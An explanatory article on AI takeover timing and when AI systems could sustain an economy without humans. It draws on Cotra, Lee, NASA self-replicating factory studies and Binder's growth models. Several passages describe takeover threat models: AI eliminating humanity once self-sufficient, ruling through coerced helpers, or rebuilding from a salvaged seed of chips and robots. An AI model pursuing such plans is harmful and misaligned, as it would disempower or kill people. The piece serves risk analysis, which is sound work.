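# When AI could run an economy without humans, and what that means for the timing of an AI takeover

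## What it means for AI to take control and to live without people

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting control over decisions that humans now make, against human wishes. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, with the machines and industry they depend on, that could keep running and growing in number if every human died. Both are hypothetical. People who study the risks of advanced AI often discuss them together, because AI systems whose goals led them to eliminate humanity and carry on afterwards would need both. However, the two could come years or decades apart.

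The gap exists because AI software depends on hardware and human labour. People mine the quartz that becomes silicon, run the factories that turn it into chips, keep power stations going and replace failed parts. An AI system might become able to outmanoeuvre governments while still depending on people for this work.

### Misalignment, takeover and extinction

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment can be mild, as in a chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned good ratings in training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical study of the case for expecting AI to seek power, grants that some degree of misalignment would be unsurprising. But an argument that AI would take over requires much stronger misalignment, in which AI systems would pursue their goals so far that success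 would permanently disempower humanity. Whether developers will ever build such systems is a separate dispute. Questions about timing assume such systems exist and concern what they could do, and when.

The meaning of "takeover" also varies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), reserves it for the full disempowerment of humanity, which excludes lesser misconduct such as an AI escaping onto the internet to get more freedom and resources. He also allows that humans could be disempowered without any individual AI aiming for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the broader phrase "loss of control", which covers both people passively ceding control to AI systems and AI systems actively undermining the controls on them. A takeover is the active kind, since it goes against human wishes.

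No clear line marks the point at which people lose control to AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one, and one group can lose control while another keeps it. For example, a government that could no longer follow how its power grid balances supply and demand might still decide how much electricity the country generates.

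Extinction is one possible form of AI takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints that each need their own causal explanation. Permanently disempowered humans could still be numerous and materially prosperous, but they would have no say in where civilisation goes. Extinction is harder to bring about because populations are scattered and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. A process that wrecked every global institution would still need another mechanism to kill the survivors.

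### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, defined the other milestone in *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She considers a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. By her test, this set is self-sufficient if the AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. "Indefinitely" means until they reach hard physical limits, such as the number of AI systems the Earth can support.

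To pass the test, the number of AI copies has to grow, so maintaining the existing machines would not be enough. The AI systems might begin by making their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Those efficiency gains would run out, and further growth would require new mines, chips, buildings and power stations. Cotra expects that a self-sufficient AI population would quickly train far more capable successors, but she does not require this because she wants a minimal threshold.

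Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the milestone people usually argue about, is a different standard from Cotra's. She quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", alongside one from Wikipedia that mentions only cognitive tasks. AI could meet the Wikipedia definition in a world without robots. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, came closer to Cotra's idea in a post that Coinlive reported. He defined AGI as AI that could carry on civilisation by itself if all humans vanished and someone had loaded it into robot bodies. His test assumes AI is given the bodies, while Cotra's requires them to be in place already, along with everything that keeps them working.

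Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as capability. Suppose AI systems could run robots that build and repair power stations, but utilities still employed people to do it. If everyone then died, the AI systems would have to build and deploy the missing robots before the grid failed. Cotra concedes that they might or might not find an ingenious way to manage this. She considers the dependence on deployment a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a longer delay has a substantive disagreement with her. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, is one such person. In their debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn't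 Need Humans?*, Cotra considers self-sufficiency more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

The AI production stack is everything needed to make and run AI: mines, materials, chip factories and their equipment, power, data centres, transport and repair. A robot economy is broader, with machines doing all physical and mental work, including making more machines. AI systems could in principle keep running with much less than a robot economy, since they don't need restaurants or dentists. But Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, objected that chips and energy are very hard to separate from the rest of the economy, because thousands of component parts come from upstream firms that have less incentive to automate. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could do jobs too obscure to justify a specialised machine.

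Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which nobody can tell whether AI has become self-sufficient. AI systems would be doing most of the research and development, robots would be everywhere, and a few people would still be doing scattered jobs along the stack. It would be unclear how replaceable those people were, because nobody can run the test to find out. An engineer who visits a chemical plant twice a year might be a convenience, or might be the only one who knows why a certain valve sticks.

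Measuring degrees of dependence on people helps a little. In an earlier preprint on whether AI systems could sustain themselves, Yamakawa rated how hard each necessary task would be with full, remote or no human support. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discuss weaker milestones, based on how many people a given AI population needs and whether those people need expertise or could do physical jobs by following an AI's real-time instructions through cameras and earpieces. Observers could see the number of people needed fall well before it reached zero.

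### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra broke automation into three thresholds that apply to any sector of the economy. Her main example is farming. She guesses that output would fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters. But if no human could do any farm work, output would fall to zero, as it would have in the year 1000. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive.

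To define the thresholds exactly, let *h* be the share of a sector's output that would be lost if the humans left, and *m* the share that would be lost if the AI systems and their machines left.

| Threshold | Condition | In AI research | In AI production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *h* is below 100% | AI systems alone make some progress, however slowly | Machines alone turn out some chips, power and robots |
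| Parity | *m* is larger than *h* | Losing the AI systems slows research more than losing every researcher | Losing the AI systems and robots cuts output more than losing every worker |
| Supremacy | *h* is below zero | Research speeds up when the humans go | The stack produces more without people in it |

Farming today has an *m* above 90% and an *h* of 100%, so it has passed none of the three. The definitions imply that any one sector passes them in order. Since *m* cannot exceed 100%, parity is impossible while *h* is 100%, and a sector where humans only get in the way has passed parity. Cotra's example of supremacy is chess, where the best a human teamed with a computer can do is defer to it on every move.

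Adequacy in AI production is a somewhat weaker condition than self-sufficiency. A stack that produced a few chips without human help would be adequate, even if its chips were wearing out faster than it could replace them. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimates that advanced AI chips last about five to seven years. A stack running without people would therefore have to replace between 14% and 20% of its chips every year to maintain its size, and more to grow. More efficient software could mask a shortfall for a while.

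The automation of AI research is much further along. In 2026, Cotra judged it to be just short of adequacy. She thought that if giant teams of AI agents replaced all the human researchers, progress would grind to a halt within weeks, though this view was tentative. No company would hand over its research as soon as AI could barely manage it, so AI could cross the threshold without anyone noticing. Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which firing a leading company's entire technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, which is somewhat beyond parity.

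Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, took another approach. It split the work of a leading AI company into over sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Such scores can show that AI is getting closer to adequacy, but their average can't show when AI reaches it, because one indispensable task that only people can do keeps *h* at 100%, however high the other scores are.

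Cotra expects AI research to pass all three thresholds before AI production passes its first. She thinks the AI systems produced by fully automated research would learn new skills from far less data than today's systems need, including how to operate robots and how to run a mine or a chip factory. The remaining work would mostly be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Much of the disagreement about dates is over how much other work would remain. Cotra thinks that by the time of supremacy in AI production, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they were inclined to. It is unclear how much earlier they could do so.

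### Why the two milestones can come apart

An AI system that killed everyone would survive only if it could already sustain itself without people. AI Impacts argues that murdering all humans would be suicide for an AI that still relied on a human-run power grid and on chip engineers whose know-how nobody has written down. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a related result in a formal model of two interacting populations, where AI systems suffer shared failures and humans restore them. As long as AI cannot restore itself, a shrinking human population also reduces AI growth, and under the model's assumptions AI cannot push the human population to zero. This limit no longer holds once AI can restore itself.

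This protection is limited. The model allows the human population to decline a long way, and its outcome comes from natural selection, without any planning by an AI. The argument from suicide applies only if the AI has long-term goals that survival would serve, as AI Impacts admits. The AI must also correctly judge its dependence on people, which would be difficult during the ambiguous period.

Rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep robust control while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. They could then use that control to get the missing infrastructure built, by manipulation or force.

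*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes two scenarios in which one milestone arrives without the other. In the first, AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, win a global war with the help of human allies, and keep life pleasant for the survivors they rule. They then quietly build a fleet of robots that can run an economy without people, and finally exterminate the survivors. In the second, robotics companies have fleets that mine and manufacture to make more robots, but AI never takes control. Human executives stay in charge, and most people die after one company releases a bioweapon during a war with governments. Both stories are invented and offered as possibilities. They show that the two milestones can coherently be imagined separately, but not that either story is likely.

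### Four intervals on the way to self-sufficiency

The time left before AI could live without people divides into four intervals. One ends when AI can do all the mental work in the production stack, including work that now depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but manuals don't record. Another ends when robots can do the physical work cheaply and reliably enough to replace human bodies, which last for decades. The third is the time it takes to build enough of those robots and put them where the work is. The last is the time it takes to remove the remaining human tasks. Cotra and Lee disagree about nearly all of this. Cotra suspects that the brains of today's humanoid robots hold them back more than their bodies do. Lee points to hands, battery life and repair costs, and expects firms to automate 95% to 99% of a job and keep hiring a person for the rest. If the rest is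 indispensable, that sector has still not reached adequacy.

The intervals can overlap, so adding them up does not give a date. Factories already make at least thousands of humanoid robots, though the robots are not yet very useful, so manufacturing has begun to expand before the mental or the physical problem is solved. In a made-up example where the four intervals take 5, 8, 10 and 7 years, self-sufficiency is 30 years away if they run one after another, and 10 years away if all four start today and none has to wait for another.

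Progress in one interval can also make up for weakness in another. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after machines were redesigned with bigger knobs. Cotra does not rule out a route without humanoid robots, in which AI systems far more intelligent than people direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves.

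## What machines would have to do to keep themselves running

If every human died, an AI population could keep running only by taking over the work people now do at each stage of production. Some of that work is constant maintenance, which Cotra compares in Planned Obsolescence to the way living bodies fight decay. Robots would have to maintain the power supply, buildings and chips, or the AI systems would shut down. Over longer periods, the AI systems would have to replace materials and energy sources that ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

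Nobody has built a system that can do all this. The engineering evidence consists of descriptions of the existing supply chain and designs for self-replicating factories, mostly for use in space.

### From quartz to a working data centre

GLOBAÏA's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026), an interactive map, traces the supply chain behind AI through 13 countries and more than 60 companies, from quartz deposits to undersea cables. One route runs from sugar cane to AI chips. The map also marks bottlenecks, where a single company or region controls most of the world's supply.

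The supply chain for chips starts with silicon from very pure quartz, metals for the wiring, and small amounts of elements such as boron, which changes how silicon conducts electricity. Excavators and trucks move the rock, but people survey the deposits, set explosives, drive or supervise the vehicles and repair machinery that the rock wears down. Processing plants then turn quartz into silicon, purify it, grow it into large crystals and slice the crystals into thin discs called wafers. Machines do the melting and cutting, while people look after the furnaces, handle dangerous chemicals and work out why a batch is impure.

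At the chip factory, or fab, lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on each wafer. Other machines etch the patterns and add new layers, and the process repeats many times. In a debate with Cotra, Lee assumed that machines already do most of the routine work in a fab and that people are there largely to fix them, including at night, though he said he did not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view. Lithography machines also have their own supply chain of specialists, who make the lenses, lasers and other precise parts and install and service the finished machines. Packaging plants cut the finished wafers into chips, test them and join them to memory and wiring. Workers there set up the equipment for each new product and track down faults.

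The finished chips need a building, electricity and cooling. Crews build the data centres, power stations and the lines between them. Operators then balance power supply and demand, and technicians replace failed boards, cables, pumps and transformers. Some of this work happens in awkward places. Lee's examples include climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it.

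Drivers, ship crews and dock workers move goods between these steps. Lee expects that even a self-driving truck would need someone to unload it. The equipment at every step also needs repairs, as do the tools and vehicles that repair crews use. A stack without people would need robots for all of these jobs and a way to repair the robots. No major sector of the economy has yet reached adequacy by the measure Cotra uses in Planned Obsolescence.

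### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its required parts, materials, energy and know-how that a self-reproducing system supplies itself. Industry on Earth already has full closure if people are counted as part of it, since it makes all the machines that make its machines, but keeping closure without people is hard.

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on how a machine might reproduce. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, describes his informal design. A machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts with a tape of instructions. It picks up a part, attaches it if the instructions require it, and otherwise throws it back. When the machine has built a second body, it copies the tape into that body and switches it on.

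The copying step answers critics who had argued that a machine able to copy itself must contain a full description of itself, which must contain a description of the description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann's machine uses its tape in two ways, as instructions to follow and as an object to copy, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself. He later gave a formal proof in a mathematical model, a checkerboard on which every square is in one of 29 states and reacts to its four neighbours.

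The proof shows that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, but not that a real machine could find or make its parts, because von Neumann's machine is supplied with them. He pointed out that the problem becomes trivial if the parts are complex enough. NASA's team considered a robot that only has to put a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. Such a robot reproduces in a sense, but all the difficult work of building the new robot has been done elsewhere.

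Whether a machine can copy itself depends on what it starts with. NASA's team proposed a series of milestones in which a system would copy itself first from finished parts, then from feedstock such as bars and plates, and finally from raw materials alone. Working machines are still near the beginning of that series. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) names the RepRap, a 3D printer, as probably the closest to copying itself. Its first version could print half of its own plastic parts, but no metal parts or electronics.

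### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 study tried to design a system that would start from raw materials. A rocket would land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Mining robots would dig up soil, and paving robots would melt some of the ground into basalt slabs for the factory to stand on. Chemical plants would use acid to separate the soil into useful elements. Other machines would cast and cut parts, and assembly robots would put them together under a canopy of solar cells.

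Freitas and Zachary (1981), who described the design, estimated that the seed would need about 1.7 megawatts of power and could make another 100 tons of its own components in a year. The 100 tons and the one year were both starting assumptions. The team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly land that much, and partly because some equipment would not shrink much further. The smallest practical acid plant, for example, weighed about a ton. Freitas and Zachary called their numbers crude estimates and presented the design as a proof of principle.

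The NASA team divided closure into matter, energy and information. A system has information closure if it can direct all the work of building itself. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had reached 90% to 96% closure of matter, but only in paper designs for factories that did not copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, report that the NASA team's design, which also existed only on paper, aimed for 100% closure of materials, parts and energy, including a plant to make chips. The team did not insist on full closure of information, so people on Earth could still have run the factory by remote control.

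The team calculated closure of materials one chemical element at a time. Let *o* be an element's share of the factory's mass, *s* its share of the lunar soil, and *e* the fraction of it that processing recovers. To get enough of that element for one kilogram of new factory, the robots have to process *r* kilograms of soil, where

*r* = *o* / (*e* × *s*)

If the factory extracts every element from the same soil, the element with the largest *r* determines how much soil it needs. If the robots process only *R* kilograms, they get the full share *o* of each element whose *r* is at most *R*, but only *o* × *R*/*r* of each scarcer one. The factory's closure is the sum of these amounts.

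For example, an imaginary machine might be 60% iron, 39% aluminium and 1% copper. In NASA's figures, lunar soil is 13.2% iron and 6.8% aluminium but has only 14.4 parts per million of copper, and processing recovers 93% of each. One kilogram of machine then needs 4.9 kilograms of soil for its iron, 6.2 for its aluminium and about 750 for its copper. Processing 6.2 kilograms supplies all the iron and aluminium, which gives 99% closure, but supplying the copper as well requires about 120 times as much soil.

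The NASA team ran the same calculation for three guesses about what a self-copying factory would contain.

| Assumed composition | Number of elements | Soil for full closure, per kg of factory |
|---|---|---|
| US industrial consumption, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average US use of non-fuel resources, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The team's own estimate for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

All three passed 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to settle for 90% to 95% and send the rest from Earth. These imports became known as "vitamins", because a small amount keeps the whole system going. A factory without them would need a simpler design. The team got its own figure down to 45 kilograms by choosing parts that used few elements, all fairly common on the Moon.

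These soil figures don't apply to Earth, where ores concentrate metals and industry has already refined a great deal of them. But on Earth too, a small fraction of a machine can take more effort to produce than all the rest.

### Why making 95% of yourself may not be enough

Closure by mass doesn't measure how much each part matters. The chip plant in NASA's design accounted for 7 of the 100 tons. Without it, the factory could still make 93% of its own mass, but it couldn't make computers for its new machines.

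Imports also limit how many copies the system can make. A 100-ton factory that makes 95% of its own mass needs 5 tons of imports for each copy. A store of 50 tons is enough for ten copies, but repairs to existing machines use the same store, so the actual number would be lower. When the store runs out, growth stops, however quickly the factory can make the other 95 tons of each copy.

The imports tend to be the same kinds of parts in every design. Freitas and Zachary list microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. A National Space Society account describes a proposed space factory that would build solar power satellites from roughly 90% lunar material, with the rest made up of materials the Moon lacks and components that are too difficult to make in space. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a spacecraft that would carry its circuits, power cables and laser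 optics from Earth, because machines able to print them would be large and heavy and would themselves need a sophisticated industry. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) similarly recommends bringing computers, lasers and some chemicals from Earth. It explains that self-replication is difficult because a more complex system can work with simpler inputs but has a harder time reproducing all of its own complexity.

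*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) avoids much of the problem by replacing electronics with gears, levers, springs and cams. These are much easier to make than semiconductors, which need pure materials and micrometre precision. Even so, the design is fully self-sufficient only until the supplies from the original spacecraft run out. An AI population couldn't replace its electronics this way, because the AI systems themselves run on chips.

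Adding machines to make the missing parts doesn't always help, because the new machines have parts too. Freitas and Zachary give a condition for the process to end: each part must require, on average, fewer than one new kind of part to make it. If that average is a constant *a*, a design that starts with *P* kinds of part ends up with

*P* + *aP* + *a*²*P* + … = *P* / (1 − *a*)

A design with 1,000 kinds of part would grow to 2,000 if *a* were 0.5, and to 20,000 if *a* were 0.95. If *a* were 1 or more, the list would never end. Industry on Earth uses a finite list of parts, so the list can end. However, NASA's report says that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown", and it leaves open whether a fully automated factory would be efficient. It says that keeping a few people on site might be the cheapest way to deal with unforeseen problems.

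### Living on what people left behind

If people died suddenly, they would leave behind chips, vehicles, solar panels, warehouses of spare parts and a lot of refined metal, so AI systems on Earth would not have to start from a 100-ton seed. AI systems that could not yet make chips might keep running on these stocks for a while without being self-sufficient.

Electricity would probably fail first. Power stations need fuel, and grids need operators and repair crews. One participant in an online exchange about this scenario expected grids to collapse within days. Data centres have backup generators, but those also run out of fuel. Cooling would then stop too, so most AI systems would go offline while their chips were still in good condition. An AI population that already had robots running power stations and repairing lines would avoid this.

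If the power stayed on, chips would last much longer. If they lasted as long as AI Impacts estimates, about a sixth of working chips would fail each year, and a data centre with spares for 10% of its chips would use them up in about seven months. With no new production, about 16% of the original chips would still work after ten years if the failure rate stayed the same.

The AI systems could make their chips last longer. If they needed only a few copies of themselves, they could switch off most of the chips and save them as spares. Running chips cooler and keeping them free of dust could also help. If the average life rose to 30 years, about 71% of the chips would still work after ten years. But other parts might wear out sooner, and a single missing pump seal could stop a machine whose chips still worked. Stripping some machines to repair others would delay this but leave fewer machines.

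To do more than survive, the machines would have to make new parts faster than the old ones failed. According to Freitas and Zachary, a system has to be able to make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A stack that had only just reached adequacy could still make too few parts or make them too slowly.

### The smallest seed that could rebuild

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same online exchange that a very small set of working machines would be enough to start with. He imagined that all humans had died and left behind one chip, a solar panel to power it, and two robots. The chip would run an AI as capable as von Neumann, which would operate the robots. The robots would scavenge another chip and panel to run a second AI. The two AIs would repair each other and build more robots from salvaged parts. Byrnes noted that students had built crude,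 fingerless robots for about $20,000 that could vacuum, make coffee and cook when someone operated them remotely.

Byrnes accepted that this population would be far from making its own chips, but he thought it would have plenty of time. He said that solar cells can work for 30 years and chips for decades if treated carefully, and that the population could collect hundreds of millions of chips from homes and data centres.

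He also argued that the AI systems could get by with a much simpler chip industry than today's, which companies designed to keep costs down. They could draw circuits with electron-beam machines, which are far easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines and can draw finer patterns, but are very slow. An AI with no competitors might make up for the slowness by filling square kilometres of warehouses with millions of these machines, which a human company would never do. NASA's team had made a similar choice when it cut the number of elements in its factory, giving up some performance for a design that was easier to reproduce.

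His critic replied that robots and solar equipment depend on industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Generators would break down and the grid would fail, so the AI would have at most two weeks of power, far too little time to rebuild anything. The critic also guessed that it would take at least 300 to 3,000 years before an AI that took over without first automating the economy could keep producing robots, since it would have little computing power and fewer easily accessible resources.

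Byrnes pointed out that he had included solar panels so that his seed would not need a grid. He granted that many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but thought a resourceful engineer could rewire one with car batteries and common parts. The critic then conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly. Their disagreement had mostly been about which scenario they were discussing, not whether a small seed could survive.

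Even with the concession, Byrnes's seed might not work. The seed depends on a human-level AI running on about one chip. If each copy needed a rack of chips in a cooled building, collecting one more chip and panel would not add another AI. The robots would also have to do delicate repairs, such as rebuilding each other's motors, and being able to make coffee is weak evidence that they could. And the population would have to restore chipmaking before it ran out of useful salvage. Neither side calculated how long this would take.

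If Byrnes is right, the test of self-sufficiency is easier to pass than it sounds, because the population of machines could shrink enormously after people died and still recover. But the AI systems would have to be willing to accept that loss and have reason to expect that their few remaining robots would be enough for a recovery.

### How many people the stack still needs

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population. Lee agreed in their debate, but neither had a count to support the figure. Cotra wants someone to produce one. She suggests finding out how automated each part of the stack is today, including power production and the fabs of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. This would show how many people, machines and power stations it takes to support millions of AI systems. She would then track how quickly the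 number of people fell.

No one seems to have mapped the whole supply chain behind AI and the work people do at each step. GLOBAÏA organises its map by stage, country and company, and its description of the chain includes no count of workers. MacroPolo's *Making the AI Chip*, an older map, shows where the inputs to AI chips come from, with tonnages mostly for 2019. Epoch AI's list of over sixty tasks covers the work of an AI company, but not that of the mines and factories supplying it. Official input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, come closer to covering the whole chain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses them to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. But the tables don't show the manual tasks workers do, and they can be too coarse. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, its author acknowledges that a bottleneck in semiconductors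 might not show up because chips are part of a larger sector.

Cotra thinks that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies to do physical work, and asked Lee whether only thousands of those might eventually have to be human. Lee thought it would take more, because each site would need someone to do the part of the job that machines can't. If the supply chain needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, even if robots do 99% of the work there. He didn't know whether the number of people needed would be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

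His argument implies that the number of sites can matter more than the amount of work. Suppose the stack has 10,000 sites, and each needs one person on hand at all times. With four people sharing each post, that takes 40,000 people, even if each works only a few minutes a day. Better robots would not reduce this number until some sites needed nobody at all.

Some jobs can wait, though, so one person could travel between many machines that each need human work only twice a year. AI systems could also redesign a site so that the tasks still needing people came at predictable times, or keep enough Chilean copper in stock to last between visits. Lee's argument is strongest where a fault needs immediate attention and stopping is costly, as might be true of a furnace or a power station.

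Counting the people in one building can be a misleading way to measure progress. Freitas and Zachary reported that in 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots with only 100 human supervisors. The company expected the plant to employ 200 people within five years, less than a tenth as many as an ordinary machine factory with the same output. Even if such a factory employed nobody, it would depend on people if they mined its metals and ran its power station.

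Lee also argued that if the stack needed only a thousand human bodies, even low-quality robots could replace them, because the AI systems would have the resources to repair or rebuild each robot every week. On this view, the last thousand people would be much easier to replace than the last ten million, and full self-sufficiency might follow soon after. It might not if the last thousand were needed for skills that no robot had. Cotra is interested in the range from a million down to a thousand for another reason. An AI that needed so few people might get by with coerced or willing helpers.

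### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Dexterous robots would still need to know what to do. Lee thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem, and much of this knowledge is tacit. Lee believes other industries depend on people in the same way.

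In NASA's terms, this would be a failure of information closure. The matter and energy would be there, but nobody would know how to use them. A stack could therefore have enough robots on the day people died and still stop working.

Cotra replies that she expects companies to have trained AI systems on this knowledge already, because automating what the Taiwanese worker does would be profitable. The training would use reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving a score. Even if nobody had trained them, she thinks AI systems could become intelligent enough to learn an unfamiliar job quickly, by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and then experimenting. Her forecast of self-sufficiency within ten years assumes that companies will be automating physical and mental work at the same time.

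Her claim about training depends on whether companies will want to do it. Lee questioned whether replacing fab workers would save much beyond their salaries, since a fab might not run much faster without them. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can comfortably supply, and Collier added that attempts to bring chipmaking back to the United States face a shortage of trained people. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspected that the obstacle to building them may be the same expertise that is hard to write down.

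If he is right, companies have a strong reason to capture tacit knowledge but will find it difficult. They could record what workers do and the state of the machines before and after, and let AI systems learn from the results. This would work best for common problems, since a fault that one engineer has seen once in twenty years would leave little to learn from. A small supplier whose valves go into every fab might also not have the same incentive.

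Cotra's claim about learning by trial and error would cover such cases, but experiments in a fab take time. A wafer goes through a long sequence of steps before anyone can test the finished chip. If one trial took three months, an AI could run hundreds side by side but only four one after another each year, and a fault that needed twenty rounds would take five years to solve. Simulations and tests on partly finished wafers could shorten this, but the existing chips would be wearing out in the meantime.

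Neither side's view has been tested, because no country has lost all its chip engineers and then tried to restart its fabs with AI. Lee's thought experiment also has people doing the job, and people learn slowly and can't copy what they know to one another. Once one AI system had worked out the right settings for a machine, it could share them with every other copy of itself. That would help most with machines of the same type, and least with a machine that behaves differently from all the others.

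## Economic models of how fast a robot economy could grow

Even if AI systems and robots had learned every job in the economy, there would still be too few robots to do the work, and most of the factories needed to build them would not exist yet. Some economists and AI researchers have modelled how quickly machines could multiply from that point. The fast-growth models assume that AI and robots can already do all the work, so they estimate how long the growth would take but not when it would begin.

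### How to calculate the speed limit

Official input-output tables have a column for each industry. The aluminium column, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of the metal. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that the projection was right to within a couple of percentage points.

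John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. In a simple imaginary economy, every machine works in either a factory or a smelter. Each factory machine builds two new machines a year, using 3 tonnes of metal for each, and each smelter machine produces 6 tonnes of metal a year. If 100 machines are split evenly between the two, the smelter produces 300 tonnes of metal a year, which is just enough for the factory to build 100 new machines. If a tenth of the existing machines wear out each year, the net gain is 90, and the growth rate is 0.9 a year. This is a continuous rate, like interest that compounds at every moment, so the number of machines doubles in 0.693/0.9 years, or about nine months.

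With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the annual output of each industry. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* is new capital, where *B* gives the buildings and equipment needed per unit of output. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of *g* at which the two sides are equal and every industry produces something.

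An economy can grow this fast only if its industries are in the right proportions. If 90 of the 100 machines were stuck in the smelter, the other 10 would build only 20 machines a year and use 60 of the 540 tonnes of metal the smelter could make. Today's economies are similarly unbalanced, because about four-fifths of output goes to consumption, according to Binder. He argues that investing much more would be pointless while every new factory needs workers. If factories could also build their own workers, the need for workers would no longer be a reason to limit investment.

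### Doubling in about a year with the methods of 2017

*The AI Industrial Explosion* is the first part of a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It applies von Neumann's method to US tables for 2017 covering 398 industries, and assumes that machines can do all the work but that technology otherwise stays the same. The growth rate then depends heavily on how many hours plants run.

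| How hard plants run | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Growth rate if robots and computing cost ten times as much | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.56 | 15 months | 0.33 | 25 months |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.72 | 12 months | 0.42 | 20 months |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.79 | 11 months | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Every hour of the year | 1.26 | 7 months | 0.69 | 12 months |

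Most of the work in an economy growing at these rates would go into expanding it. Machinery would rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from about 5% to almost 20%.

Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder prices a robot body at $30,000. Working around the clock, it replaces about four full-time employees and does roughly $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. He uses humanoid robots because a capable enough one could in principle take over any physical job without a redesigned workplace, but he doesn't assume they are the best machines for the job.

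The number of chips needed for the AI systems that run the robots is much less certain. Binder uses Carlsmith's estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If that is right, a server with eight AI chips does the work of about 130 people and costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. However, Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If the central estimate is in the middle of that range, the top is 100 times higher, but the table only shows the effect of a tenfold increase.

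In his later article, Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. But in his table, the increase lengthens the doubling time at round-the-clock operation from 11 months to 18, which is a considerable slowdown. An economy that doubled every 18 months would still be growing far faster than any economy ever has.

Rapid growth would also use up the best mines. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900, compared with about 0.5% today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that in an economy ten times larger, miners would be digging ore that is about 0.15% copper, and each tonne of copper would require 3.3 times as much mining equipment. But metal mining is a small industry, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Binder finds that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02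 over the first several doublings.

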